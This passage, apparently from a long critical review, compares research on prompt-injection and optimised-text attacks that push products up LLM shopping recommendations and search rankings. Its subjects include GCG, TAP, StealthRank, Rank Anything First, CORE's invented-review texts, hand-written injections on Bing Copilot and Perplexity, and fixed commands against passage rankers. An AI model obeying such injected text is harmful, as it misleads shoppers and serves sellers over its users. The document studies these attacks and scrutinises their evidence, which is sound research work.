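TAP and StealthRank selected texts by the promoted product's rank, while GCG selected them by loss, which put it at a further disadvantage when the methods were compared by rank.

### Readable texts and flagged words

GCG's texts were far less readable than the others. Tang and colleagues measured each injected text's perplexity with Vicuna-7B and checked whether the text contained any word or phrase on their list.

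| Products | Recommender model | Perplexity: StealthRank | Perplexity: TAP | Perplexity: GCG | Flagged: StealthRank | Flagged: TAP | Flagged: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | DeepSeek-7B | 58 | 20 | 16,713 | 20% | 63% | 16% |
| Catalogues | Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 35 | 2,449 | 43% | 73% | 3% |
| Catalogues | Mistral-7B | 110 | 20 | 21,956 | 13% | 60% | 10% |
| Catalogues | Vicuna-7B | 51 | 14 | 142,747 | 10% | 63% | 30% |
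| RAGDOLL | DeepSeek-7B | 56 | 16 | 10,274 | 29% | 67% | 7% |
| RAGDOLL | Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 33 | 1,726 | 48% | 66% | 1% |
| RAGDOLL | Mistral-7B | 96 | 13 | 15,866 | 13% | 50% | 4% |
| RAGDOLL | Vicuna-7B | 96 | 19 | 195,940 | 15% | 76% | 8% |

Vicuna-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so any text would have a perplexity of 32,000 if the model assigned every token the same probability. GCG's texts for Vicuna-7B had perplexities more than four times that on the catalogues and six times that on RAGDOLL, so the model assigned their tokens lower probabilities overall than if it had treated all tokens as equally likely.

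TAP had the lowest perplexity in all eight comparisons because a language model wrote its texts as ordinary sentences. It also had the highest flagged-word rate in all eight, which is consistent with instructions that encouraged the attacker model to use direct commands. GCG's flagged-word rates were low mainly because gibberish seldom contains recognisable phrases. The list of flagged words includes everyday words that honest advertising uses, so a flagged text isn't necessarily manipulative.

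StealthRank is in between on perplexity and, in most comparisons, on flagged words. Its flagged-word rate covers the texts at the end of the 2,000 steps, but Tang and colleagues also chose the text with the best ranking after each round, so the published rank and flagged-word rate may belong to different texts.

Some of the RAGDOLL perplexities seem to have been copied by mistake. All eight TAP and GCG values for laptops match the values for cameras in the other set of products to two decimal places. Correcting them would probably not change the comparison, because the gap between the two methods is so large.

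Tang and colleagues also collected 183 human judgements on pairs of texts for nine products. The participants found StealthRank's texts more fluent and persuasive than GCG's and less obviously manipulative. They saw no texts from TAP, whose lower perplexity would have made it a harder test for StealthRank.

### The 2026 re-test

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* retested GCG and StealthRank as baselines for Rank Anything First, using the same catalogues and models. The products were in random order, and each injected text had 30 tokens. Xing and colleagues ran ten trials for each promoted product and reported results separately for books, cameras and coffee machines. The 2026 figures in this table are averages across those three categories.

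| Recommender model | GCG, 2025 | GCG, 2026 | StealthRank, 2025 | StealthRank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.50 | 6.38 | 2.10 | 5.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.50 | 6.46 | 1.46 | 6.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.40 | 5.68 | 1.46 | 5.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.80 | 6.42 | 2.50 | 4.67 |

The twelve separate results for GCG ranged from 5.59 to 6.91, all worse than the 5.5 expected by chance. StealthRank's ranged from 4.34 to 7.34, and seven of the twelve were worse than 5.5. Rank Anything First scored between 2.36 and 5.33.

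One of GCG's twelve results may be a copying error, because its rank, perplexity and flagged-word rate are identical for coffee machines on Llama-3.1-8B and books on Mistral-7B. Removing either entry would not change the overall result.

StealthRank's decline is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it went from putting products first or second to doing no better than chance. Xing and colleagues write that they tuned all methods for the best performance with the same number of trials, but they were proposing a competing method, so their test wasn't neutral.

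### Why the results differ

The promoted product's position in the list could explain much of the difference, but the two papers give conflicting accounts of the 2025 test. Tang and colleagues write that the product was last during the search and at a random position when they measured its rank. Xing and colleagues write that the product was always last in earlier tests of GCG and StealthRank, and that they introduced shuffling to correct this.

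The later account is wrong about the original GCG experiment. The prompt that Kumar and Lakkaraju printed has ColdBrew Master in third place, and they also tested their texts on shuffled lists. The later account could still be right about StealthRank. The 2025 and 2026 papers share an author, so Xing and colleagues may have known what the StealthRank code did. They may instead have confused the order during the search with the order during the test.

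If the promoted product really was last in both the search and the 2025 test, Tang and colleagues tested StealthRank's texts in the position they were optimized for, at the end of the product list and right after the promoted product's description. Shuffling the list would put the text among the other products, where it wasn't optimized to work. Kumar and Lakkaraju's first texts lost much or all of their benefit under similar conditions. But if Tang and colleagues' account is correct, both papers tested random positions, and the difference must have another cause.

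The order of the products during the search may also have weakened GCG's results in both papers. Tang and colleagues always put the promoted product last, and Xing and colleagues describe shuffling the products only for the evaluation. Neither paper reports using the version of GCG that draws a new random order at each iteration, which worked much better for Kumar and Lakkaraju. GCG's poor results may therefore mostly confirm that a text optimised for one order often fails in others.

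Selection by rank might have made StealthRank's 2025 results look too good. Its program worked on five texts at once and picked the one with the best ranking after each round. Suppose all five are useless and have an equal chance of every rank from 1 to 10. If the program ranks each text once, in separate random orders, the best of the five has an expected rank of

Σ (j/10)⁵ for j = 1 to 10 ≈ 2.2

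With eight products, the figure is 1.9. StealthRank's published means were 1.46 to 2.50 for ten products and 1.87 to 2.39 for eight. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they measured the final rank on new answers, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But if they reused the answers they had used to select the text, luck alone could have produced ranks close to those they reported. On new answers, a useless text would go back to its true average of 5.5, much as in the re-test.

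Text length is a less likely cause. GCG's texts had 30 tokens in both papers, so length can't explain why its results got worse. Tang and colleagues don't list a length among StealthRank's settings, so its earlier texts may have been longer. Xing and colleagues found that longer texts generally worked better for Rank Anything First, but that 10 tokens from their method beat 30 from StealthRank. This suggests that the number of tokens matters less than how a search chooses them.

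The chat-template error in StealthRank's released code wouldn't explain the difference either if both papers relied on that code.

### When 5.5 is the wrong baseline

Xing and colleagues assume a baseline rank of 5.5, which is correct if the recommender model names all ten products, but Llama and the other small models sometimes leave products out. One of the published StealthRank texts has a rank of 11 on a list of ten cameras, so the scoring evidently gives omitted products that rank.

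Suppose the model names k of the ten products and both its selection and its order are random. A product then has a chance of k/10 of being on the list, where its average rank is (k + 1)/2. Otherwise, its rank is 11. The expected rank is therefore

(k/10) × (k + 1)/2 + (1 − k/10) × 11

| Products named in the answer | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rank without any manipulation | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

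All of GCG's ranks in the re-test are within this range. A text with no effect could have a mean rank of 6.5 if the model named only six products, so that mean doesn't show that the text harmed its product. The readability-only version of Rank Anything First had a mean rank of 5.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is what the formula gives for a model that names eight products. GCG's mean rank of 6.46 on the same model is 0.65 places worse than that result, compared with 0.96 places worse than 5.5.

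A higher baseline would also make the successful results look better. If the true average without manipulation were 6.1, Rank Anything First's average of 3.69 on Llama-3.1-8B would be a gain of 2.4 places instead of 1.8. To establish the baseline, researchers would need to rank the unmodified products with the same models and shuffled orders.

### Different perplexities and the missing TAP test

GCG's perplexity ranged from about 1,700 to 196,000 in the 2025 paper, but from 26 to 240 in the re-test. The figures fell because Xing and colleagues included the product description in the measurement, not because the texts became more readable.

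For example, a description of 70 tokens might have a perplexity of 10 and an injected text of 30 tokens a perplexity of 10,000. Perplexity is a geometric mean, so the combined figure is

(10⁷⁰ × 10,000³⁰)^(1/100) = 10^1.9 ≈ 79

This calculation assumes that joining the texts does not change either perplexity. With a description of 170 tokens, the same gibberish would give a combined perplexity of only 28. Perplexity measured on the combined text therefore depends heavily on the description's length, and a reader comparing the papers could mistake a change in measurement method for an improvement in readability.

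Tang and colleagues' mean ranks for TAP on the catalogues were 2.10 to 4.30, which imply gains of 1.2 to 3.4 places over a chance rank of 5.5. Xing and colleagues didn't test TAP, so there is no direct check on these results. The closest evidence comes from Nimase and colleagues, who ran a ranking version of TAP on three catalogues from the same source. Its average gain was 5% of the nine places between first and last, or slightly less than half a place.

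The two versions of TAP had different tasks, however, because Nimase and colleagues banned the commands that the 2024 instructions encouraged. Some of the difference may come from the style of the texts and some from how each group measured ranks. Running both sets of instructions on the same catalogues, with new shuffled orders for the final test, would separate the two causes.

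## Transfer to models the search had no access to

Sellers rarely have the weights of the model behind a shopping assistant, but they can still run GCG, StealthRank or Rank Anything First on an open model (the source model) and hope that the optimised text also works on the assistant's model. The practical value of these methods therefore depends on transfer, which is the effect of a text on a model other than its source model.

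TAP can query a closed model, but a seller who uses it may still need transfer because assistants from several companies may read the same product page text. Text found by querying one company's model has to work on the other companies' models and on the first company's next model.

A seller without the deployed model's weights can optimise text on an open model as a stand-in, develop it by querying one closed model and use it against another, or query the deployed service itself. Researchers have tested the first two options. The test of the third described below is simplified, because the researchers sent the closed model prompts they had written themselves, without the rest of the shopping service.

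### From GPT-4 Turbo to Perplexity's search model

Pfrommer and colleagues used the texts that TAP had found on GPT-4 Turbo to attack Sonar Large Online, a 2024 model from the search company Perplexity that could read web pages. They put copies of the product pages on their own web server, gave the model the links and asked it to evaluate the pages. The addresses were random characters, so they couldn't influence the ranking. They repeated the injected text 15 times on the promoted product's page in case the service used only parts of the page.

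On Sonar, the promoted products gained an average of 2.89 points, or 54% of the possible gain. By the same estimate as for the other models, they rose from a score of about 2.7 to 5.6, or from around sixth place to between third and fourth. With the same texts, products had gained 5.00 points on GPT-4 Turbo, or 83% of the possible gain. The transferred texts did about as well on Sonar as TAP did on GPT-3.5 Turbo by querying it directly, which achieved 58% of the possible gain.

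The selection effects described earlier, rather than a loss in transfer, may explain some of the drop from 83% on GPT-4 Turbo to 54% on Sonar. They may have inflated the GPT-4 Turbo figure, but they don't affect the Sonar figure, because Sonar's answers weren't used to choose the texts or the products.

The test also made success easier by giving the model links to all the pages, so the promoted page didn't have to appear in the search results. A page with 15 copies of a text may also have more influence than a page with one copy, which is what the GPT-4 Turbo experiment used.

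Perplexity offered no API for its full search product, so Pfrommer and colleagues could test it only informally. They report that it seemed similarly vulnerable. The 54% therefore applies to a model given a fixed set of links, and the evidence for the service consumers used in 2024 is anecdotal.

### From Llama to other small models and to GPT-5.1

*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* tests the case of a seller who has access only to an open model. Xing and colleagues optimised texts for cameras on Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on three other small open models and on GPT-5.1, a closed OpenAI model from November 2025. For the open models, the paper also reports ranks for texts optimised directly on the tested model, which show how much a seller loses by optimising on a different one.

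| Tested model | Rank Anything First, optimised on Llama-3.1-8B | Rank Anything First, optimised on the tested model | StealthRank, optimised on Llama-3.1-8B | StealthRank, optimised on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.37 | 3.37 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.54 | 5.78 | 4.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 3.82 | 6.71 | 6.10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 4.03 | 5.26 | 4.96 |
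| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | no weights available | 5.95 | no weights available |

In Rank Anything First, using a stand-in model made the attack only slightly less effective on the small models. Texts optimised on Llama-3.1-8B had an average rank of 3.58 on the other three, compared with 3.46 for texts optimised on each model directly. On Vicuna-7B, the transferred texts did better than those optimised on Vicuna itself, which suggests that differences of about half a place are within the noise of the search.

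StealthRank lost about 0.8 places on average when its texts came from Llama-3.1-8B instead of the tested model. Xing and colleagues conclude that its texts are overfitted to the source model. However, StealthRank's mean rank on Llama-3.1-8B was 5.20, hardly better than the 5.5 expected by chance, so the texts had almost no effect to transfer.

Neither method shows a clear effect on GPT-5.1. Both mean ranks are slightly worse than 5.5, the average if every rank from 1 to 10 were equally likely. The gap between the methods is only 0.19 places, and with equally likely ranks its standard error would be about 0.4 places even with 100 trials per method. Xing and colleagues write that they don't claim to manipulate closed models reliably and that doing so remains an open problem.

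They also suggest that natural-sounding texts remain partly effective on closed models, but their data don't establish this because they didn't test how GPT-5.1 ranks the cameras without the texts. The texts would have lowered the promoted cameras' ranking if their average position was already 4, but improved it considerably if it was 8.

### A stand-in compared with direct queries

A third study, *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compares a gradient search on an open stand-in model with a search that queries the closed model. It introduced CORE, a set of methods for promoting products, and ProductBench, a dataset for testing them. ProductBench covers 15 Amazon product categories with 200 products in each, and lists the top ten search results for every product. The promoted product was always last in the prompt, the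 hard starting point described earlier. Newer models have since replaced all four of the closed models tested.

The first CORE method uses Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in for the closed model. It puts a few of the closed model's recommendations in the stand-in's prompt so that the stand-in answers similarly. It then adjusts a 20-token text for 2,000 steps, much as StealthRank does. The method works on embeddings and replaces each with the nearest real token at the end, so the resulting text is gibberish.

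The second method queries the closed model. A language model drafts a text that promotes the product, and the program adds it to the product's description and gets a ranking from the closed model. A language model then compares this ranking with the desired one and revises the text. This repeats until the two rankings are similar enough or the program reaches a limit on rounds. In the main tests, the closed model also wrote and revised the texts. Jin and colleagues tried two styles, a step-by-step comparison of the products and an imitation of a customer review. The imitation reviews describe purchases and months of use that never happened.

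With the best style, CORE put the last product first in 80.3% of trials, averaged over all categories. For three categories, Jin and colleagues also ran four older methods on Llama-3.1-8B and transferred the resulting texts. The next table shows how often the promoted product came first, averaged over those three categories.

| Method | Texts optimised on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
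|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, review style | tested model | 79.8% | 84.2% | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| CORE, comparison style | tested model | 82.5% | 77.7% | 83.2% | 77.3% |
| Rank Anything First | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.7% | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| StealthRank | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 36.8% | 43.7% | 35.3% |
| CORE, gradient search | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| TAP | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3% | 24.8% | 33.3% | 24.5% |
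| GCG | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 26.8% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

TAP's result doesn't show how it compares with CORE as a method of querying a model, because the test didn't let TAP revise texts using the closed model's own answers, which is its main advantage. TAP probably also used a small model to write the texts, and Tang and colleagues had found that models of this size struggled with TAP's long prompts. CORE's query-based method works on the same principle as TAP, so a fair comparison would let both query GPT-4o and use the same attacker model.

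The published samples of CORE's two readable styles are also longer, running to more than 200 words, while the gradient search produced only 20 tokens. The gap between about 80% and 32% therefore combines the effects of access, length and style.

### What access to the tested model adds

Other experiments in the study kept the style of the text the same. In one, Jin and colleagues tested the texts found by querying GPT-4o, unchanged, on the other three models. In another, the program still queried the tested model, but GPT-4o revised the texts. The table gives average first-place rates for home and kitchen products on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3.

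| How the texts were found | Comparison style | Review style |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the tested model, which also revised the texts | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Querying the tested model, with GPT-4o revising the texts | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Querying GPT-4o, then transferring the texts | 58.8% | 64.5% |

Texts from GPT-4o still put the last product first in about 62% of trials on models that the search had never queried, about 19 points lower than with a direct search. Using a different model to revise the texts lowered the rate by only about six points when the program could still query the tested model, so most of the loss came from not having the tested model's answers.

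Even this loss may be partly a statistical effect. The rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with one trial for each of the 200 products in a category. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they collected a new answer after the loop ended. If they counted the answer that ended it, the direct results include some lucky successes, whereas the transferred texts had to succeed on a new answer. In the two retests described earlier, roughly four out of five successful texts succeeded again. At that proportion, a rate of 80% would fall to about 64%, close to the rate for transferred texts. Retesting the texts on the model they were optimised for would show how much of the loss is due to transfer.

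The gradient search's rate barely changed in the transfer test. When texts made for GPT-4o replaced texts made for the target model, the rate fell from 31.0% to 29.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 4.0 points on Claude 4 and by 2.5 points on Grok-3. The search used Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in in both cases, so the texts had already been transferred once, and the only apparent difference was which model's recommendations Llama imitated. The small drop therefore doesn't show that gibberish transfers better than readable text, but it suggests that imitating the right model matters little.

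The choice of stand-in mattered more. For home and kitchen products, the average first-place rate was 32% with Llama-3.1-8B as the stand-in, 28% with Vicuna-13B and 24% with Mistral-7B. Vicuna-13B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B despite having more parameters. The amount of random noise in the search had a similar effect. Removing the noise lowered the rate on GPT-4o from 33.0% to 26.5%, and using too much lowered the rate to 20.0%.

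In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, each of three products had a different kind of text added, and all six product orders were tested so that no kind of text had a better position overall. On GPT-4o, the product with a review came first in 55% of answers, the one with a comparison in 40% and the one with gibberish in 5%. The two readable styles beat gibberish in direct competition, but the experiment doesn't show whether gibberish is better than no added text, because every product had something added.

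### The price of direct queries

Across 1,000 searches in the comparison style, the loop took an average of 3.1 rounds on GPT-4o, 3.7 on Claude 4, 4.1 on Grok-3 and 4.6 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jin and colleagues put the cost of querying the closed model at between one and six cents per product.

These figures are probably too low. They are based on 1,285 tokens per round on GPT-4o, but ten product records as long as the published example would take about 4,000 tokens, so the count seems to leave out much of the input. The implied prices also range from $1.25 per million tokens for Gemini to $10 for GPT-4o, which is why Gemini appears cheapest although it used the most tokens. Even if a search cost several times the reported amount, it would still be much cheaper than the $9 upper estimate for TAP, and a seller would have no financial reason to use a stand-in.

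CORE needed only a few rounds, while TAP may test up to 69 texts. Jin and colleagues don't report how well CORE's first drafts worked, but they did test a looser stopping rule. The loop normally stops when the actual and desired rankings have a similarity of at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, which would let weaker drafts through, review-style texts still put the product first in 61% of trials, compared with 81% at 0.7, so the kind of text may matter more than the search that refines it. However, an appendix describes the threshold as a limit on how far a text may depart from the original item, and on that reading the result is weaker evidence about early drafts.

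As with TAP, the low cost is for a search on a simulated shopping service. Even if the real service used the same model, the finished text would still have to transfer from the seller's prompt to the service's own, and CORE doesn't test this.

### Why the studies disagree about closed models

Rank Anything First had no measurable effect on GPT-5.1, yet its texts put products first in 40% to 50% of trials in the CORE study. The two studies report different measures, which can be roughly compared. For home and kitchen products on GPT-4o, the texts put the promoted product first in 44% of trials, in the top three in 61% and in the top five in 78%. With ten products, those rates imply a mean rank between 2.8 and 4.0, much better than the 5.76 in the other study.

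GCG's results are even harder to reconcile. Xing and colleagues found that GCG did no better than chance on the open models it was optimised for. In the CORE study, however, texts written with GCG moved products from last place to first in more than a quarter of trials on closed models.

The promoted product's position in the list could explain much of the disagreement. Xing and colleagues shuffled the list, while Jin and colleagues always put the product last. If the search also put the product last, the texts had to work in only one arrangement. An unmodified product in last place almost never reached the top, so anything that disturbed the order could raise its success rate. In a shuffled list of ten, a product whose text had no effect would still come first in about 10% of trials.

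The CORE study did not test a control text, such as 20 random tokens or an ordinary sentence about the product. A control text might also raise the rank of a last-placed product in some trials, in which case the true effect of the gradient search would be less than the apparent 32%. The two studies also used different products and closed models, so position may not be the whole explanation.

### Possible reasons for weak transfer

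Xing and colleagues attribute transfer to natural wording. They argue that a fluent sentence is fluent for every model, while an odd sequence of tokens may exploit a peculiarity of one model. The CORE study's results for gradient methods fit this idea, since the methods that produced more readable text did better. Rank Anything First did best, followed by StealthRank and then GCG.

TAP's results don't fit the idea that natural wording helps a text transfer. Its texts had the lowest perplexity in Tang and colleagues' comparison, but after transfer from Llama-3.1-8B they did about as well as GCG's gibberish. Rank Anything First's texts are also readable, but they had no measurable effect on GPT-5.1. Natural wording may still help a text transfer, but it doesn't ensure that the text has much effect even on the model used in the search.

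Another possible reason is that the source model differs too much from the tested one. Jin and colleagues formalise this by assuming that the log-probability of a product coming first is a score for its text minus a penalty for its position:

log P(first) = f(text) − λk + c

Here k is the product's position in the prompt, λ is the strength of the position penalty and c is a constant. Suppose the scores that the stand-in and the closed model give to any text differ by at most δ. If a text brings the product first with probability p on the stand-in, the probability on the closed model is then, in their analysis, at least about

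p × e^(−δ)

With p = 80%, this minimum is 72% for δ = 0.1 but only 29% for δ = 1.

The formula guarantees little in practice because δ is the largest disagreement over all possible texts, and nobody has measured it. A search also tends to find texts that the stand-in model scores unusually highly, in some cases because of a peculiarity that the closed model doesn't share. The two models are therefore likely to disagree more on optimised texts than on ordinary ones.

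Jin and colleagues measured how similar each closed model's recommendations were to those of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o and ten people compared recommendations for ten products and rated their similarity in meaning and style from 1 to 5. Claude 4 came closest to Llama-3.1-8B, followed by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3. The texts from CORE's gradient search followed the same order, working best on Claude 4 and worst on Grok-3.

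That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparison-style texts optimised directly on each closed model, with no stand-in, produced the same order. Claude 4 may be easier to influence in this test than Grok-3. Similar prose also doesn't mean two models would rank the same products alike.

Some texts may seem not to transfer because the search never found wording that worked well on the source model. StealthRank hardly worked on its source model in the 2026 test. CORE's gradient search loses part of its effect when it replaces the optimised embeddings with real tokens. Over 500 texts, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.81, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues link the poorest matches to the weakest promotions. They don't report how often the finished texts worked on Llama-3.1-8B itself, so it is unclear how much of the effect was lost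 before the texts were tried on a closed model.

A larger model might also be harder to manipulate, as Xing and colleagues expected of GPT-5.1, but size or capability alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that TAP worked better on GPT-4 Turbo than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The closed models in the CORE study were also easy to influence when the search had refined the texts using those models' own answers. GPT-5.1 may resist this kind of text in general, or only texts optimised on a model as different from it as Llama-3.1-8B.

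Searching directly on GPT-5.1, then testing the result on shuffled lists with and without the injected text, would distinguish these possibilities. None of the three transfer studies includes such a search or any model newer than GPT-5.1. Caville and colleagues' searches on Claude Sonnet 5 show that direct querying can still work on a later model, but not whether text found on an open model would transfer to it.

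## What hand-written text achieves without a search

A text optimised by a search may work because it contains an instruction to the recommender model or because it contains praise for the product, and anyone could write either in a few minutes. A test of what the search adds would compare the optimised text with a single hand-written instruction and with ordinary persuasive copy, using the same products and models. The texts should be of similar length, and the tester should score them on new answers with the products shuffled.

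The main experiments with these searches include neither comparison. Kumar and Lakkaraju compared optimised pages with unmodified ones, as did Pfrommer and colleagues. Tang and colleagues compared three searches with one another, and Jin and colleagues tested no control text. The readability-only version of Rank Anything First is closer to a control, but its fluent text was not written to sell anything.

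### One attempt, a full rewrite and a tree search

Nimase and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They compared TAP's texts with a text the same attacker model wrote in one attempt, and with rewrites of the whole description in ten styles. GPT-4o mini wrote these rewrites without seeing how any recommender model ranked them. The table gives average gains on their benchmark's scale, where the highest possible average is about 0.5.

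| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 |
| Rewrite adding quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 |
| Single attempt | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Rank Anything First | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

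All the searches ran on Llama-3.1-8B, and the other columns show how the same texts did on other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP moved 24% of products into first place, the combined rewrite 22% and the single attempt 7%. TAP's lead over the combined rewrite wasn't statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. On GPT-4o mini the two were practically equal, and on Mistral-7B the rewrite gained more. A TAP search used an average of 74 answers from the recommender model, while a rewrite needed none.

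The comparison puts TAP at a disadvantage, because it could add only 60 words to the existing description, while a rewrite could change all of it. The gradient searches were also at a disadvantage, because the ranking prompt had been changed. Several of the rewriting styles add quotations, citations or statistics. The rewriting model had only the description to work from, so it probably invented many of them, which would make those rewrites misleading.

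Nimase and colleagues asked both TAP and the single attempt for natural product copy, so their benchmark has no plain instruction for comparison. *E-GEO* (2025), a test set for online shopping, includes one among its fourteen fixed attacks, in a rewrite that adds ranking instructions to the product description. Another attack adds extreme superlatives. All fourteen use the same rewriting model and ranking system as the paper's other prompts.

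### How soon TAP succeeds

Scoring TAP's first, unrevised texts would be a simpler way to see what revision adds, but Nimase and colleagues don't report those scores. Their search logs can be used to estimate how many texts a successful search tested. With Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker model, searches tested 37 texts on average. The 61% that reached first place stopped early, and the other 39% presumably used the full allowance of 72 texts. The unsuccessful searches therefore contribute 0.39 × 72 ≈ 28 to the average of 37. The successful ones contribute the remaining 9, which is 9 / 0.61 ≈ 15 texts per successful search. The same calculation gives about 11 texts with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker.

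The three unrevised texts and their nine revisions already make 12 texts. Most successful searches therefore ended after little or no revision, and the later rounds probably produced only a minority of the first-place rankings. Some early successes were luck, and some products ranked first before the search began. A seller who wrote a dozen different texts and tested them all might get much of the benefit.

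### Hand-written instructions on live services

Plain instructions have worked on commercial services as well as in simulations. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested hand-written texts on Bing Copilot and Perplexity, which use a language model to search the web and answer from the pages it finds. They created 50 pages for fictitious cameras, books and news outlets, added the texts to some of them, and asked the services for recommendations. They chose simple prompt-injection techniques from earlier work and used wording they had seen succeed, without running an optimiser.

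On Bing Copilot, injected text raised a fictitious camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. The rate for real cameras from established brands stayed at 57.9%. In a test with only fictitious cameras, Copilot always recommended both of two comparable models until an injection on one camera's page made Copilot leave the other out of many answers.

New pages rarely appear in ordinary search results, so the questions in these tests named the researchers' website, which a real shopper wouldn't do. Nestaas and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by using two existing pages about their own research group, both among the top five results for the group's name. They added a note to one page claiming that it was the only reliable source. Three models used through Perplexity (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Perplexity's default model) repeated the claim in all 23 runs in which they read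 the page.

Injected text can also affect which plugins, or outside services, a chatbot calls. The model chooses a plugin by reading descriptions that the providers wrote, much as it chooses a product. In tests, injected text made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its rivals, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%.

Unlike most product studies, the plugin tests include a comparison with ordinary copy. A description that only praised the plugin did no better than a neutral one on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals worked, even without an instruction to choose the plugin. For the search services, explicit instructions were the most effective, though addressing the model and praising the product was sometimes enough. When the injected text closely matched the wording of the shopper's question,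 the promoted camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% otherwise.

Injected instructions helped much less when competitors used them too. With four competing products, adding an injection to a product's page usually made that product come up more often, but when all four pages had one, each product came up less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several injections. In the plugin tests, it went back to choosing a neutral news service or chose none.

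These results describe services as they were in early 2024. Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the companies that March, and Microsoft added protections to Bing. The researchers expect sellers to adopt such texts, but tested only their own pages and plugins. Their experiments therefore don't show how common the practice is, or whether sellers who try it use any optimisation.

### The same instruction on different models

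How well a fixed instruction works depends heavily on the model. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends an earlier experiment with two fixed texts. One commands the model to select the passage that contains it, and the other redefines relevance so that this passage qualifies. The models ranked search passages instead of products, by choosing the better of two, choosing the best of four, or putting four in order.

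For each test, Yin and colleagues picked a passage that the model had not put first, added one of the texts to the end and ran the model again. The table shows how often the passage then came first, with up to 4,096 trials per result. It omits the command in the ordering format, where they had to use different wording because the original contained an error.

| Model | Two passages, command | Two passages, new criteria | Best of four, command | Best of four, new criteria | Ordering four, new criteria |
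|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | no valid answers |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

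Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions better. But Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest in its family, followed the command in 99.9% of the two-passage trials, more often than any larger Qwen3 model. Flan-T5 resisted both texts at both sizes tested. Yin and colleagues suggest that its older design, in which one part of the model reads the whole input before another part writes the answer, makes it less likely to follow an instruction near the end of the input. However, Flan-T5 couldn't produce a valid ordered list, which limits its use as a shopping assistant.

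The ordering format is the closest to a product list, but it had only four candidates, compared with eight or ten in most product studies, and the passages were short. The same texts tended to succeed less often in collections with longer documents, probably because they made up a smaller share of what the model read. A one-sentence instruction might therefore be less effective on a full product page.

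Even so, the results cast doubt on how much some searches contributed. TAP achieved 96% of the possible gain on Llama 3 70B in 2024. A fixed text that nobody had refined for the model came first in 99.9% of ordering trials on Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a seller targeting such a model would have good reason to try a plain instruction before running a search.

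### Sales language without instructions

Many sellers would prefer copy that doesn't address the model. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the techniques marketers use on people also influence recommender models. They tested six models from the Llama, Claude and Mistral families on products that included Kumar and Lakkaraju's catalogues. In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote one product's description around a single technique and paraphrased the others so that the promoted product wouldn't stand out by its style. The products were in random order, and each experiment ran 100 times.

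The models could recommend any number of products, so the main measure is the share of answers that included the promoted product. The table gives the range of changes in this share across models for coffee machines and cameras.

| Technique | What the description suggests | Change in recommendation rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | many people have bought the product | +9.8 to +22.4 |
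| Discount framing | the price is a reduction | +9.5 to +37.4 |
| Scarcity | few units are left | −13.5 to −22.6 |
| Exclusivity | the product is for a select few | −16.3 to −46.0 |

In the paper's table and abstract, scarcity and exclusivity lower recommendations, although one sentence in the paper lists them among the techniques that help. Storytelling and appeals to authority had mixed effects that varied by model and product.

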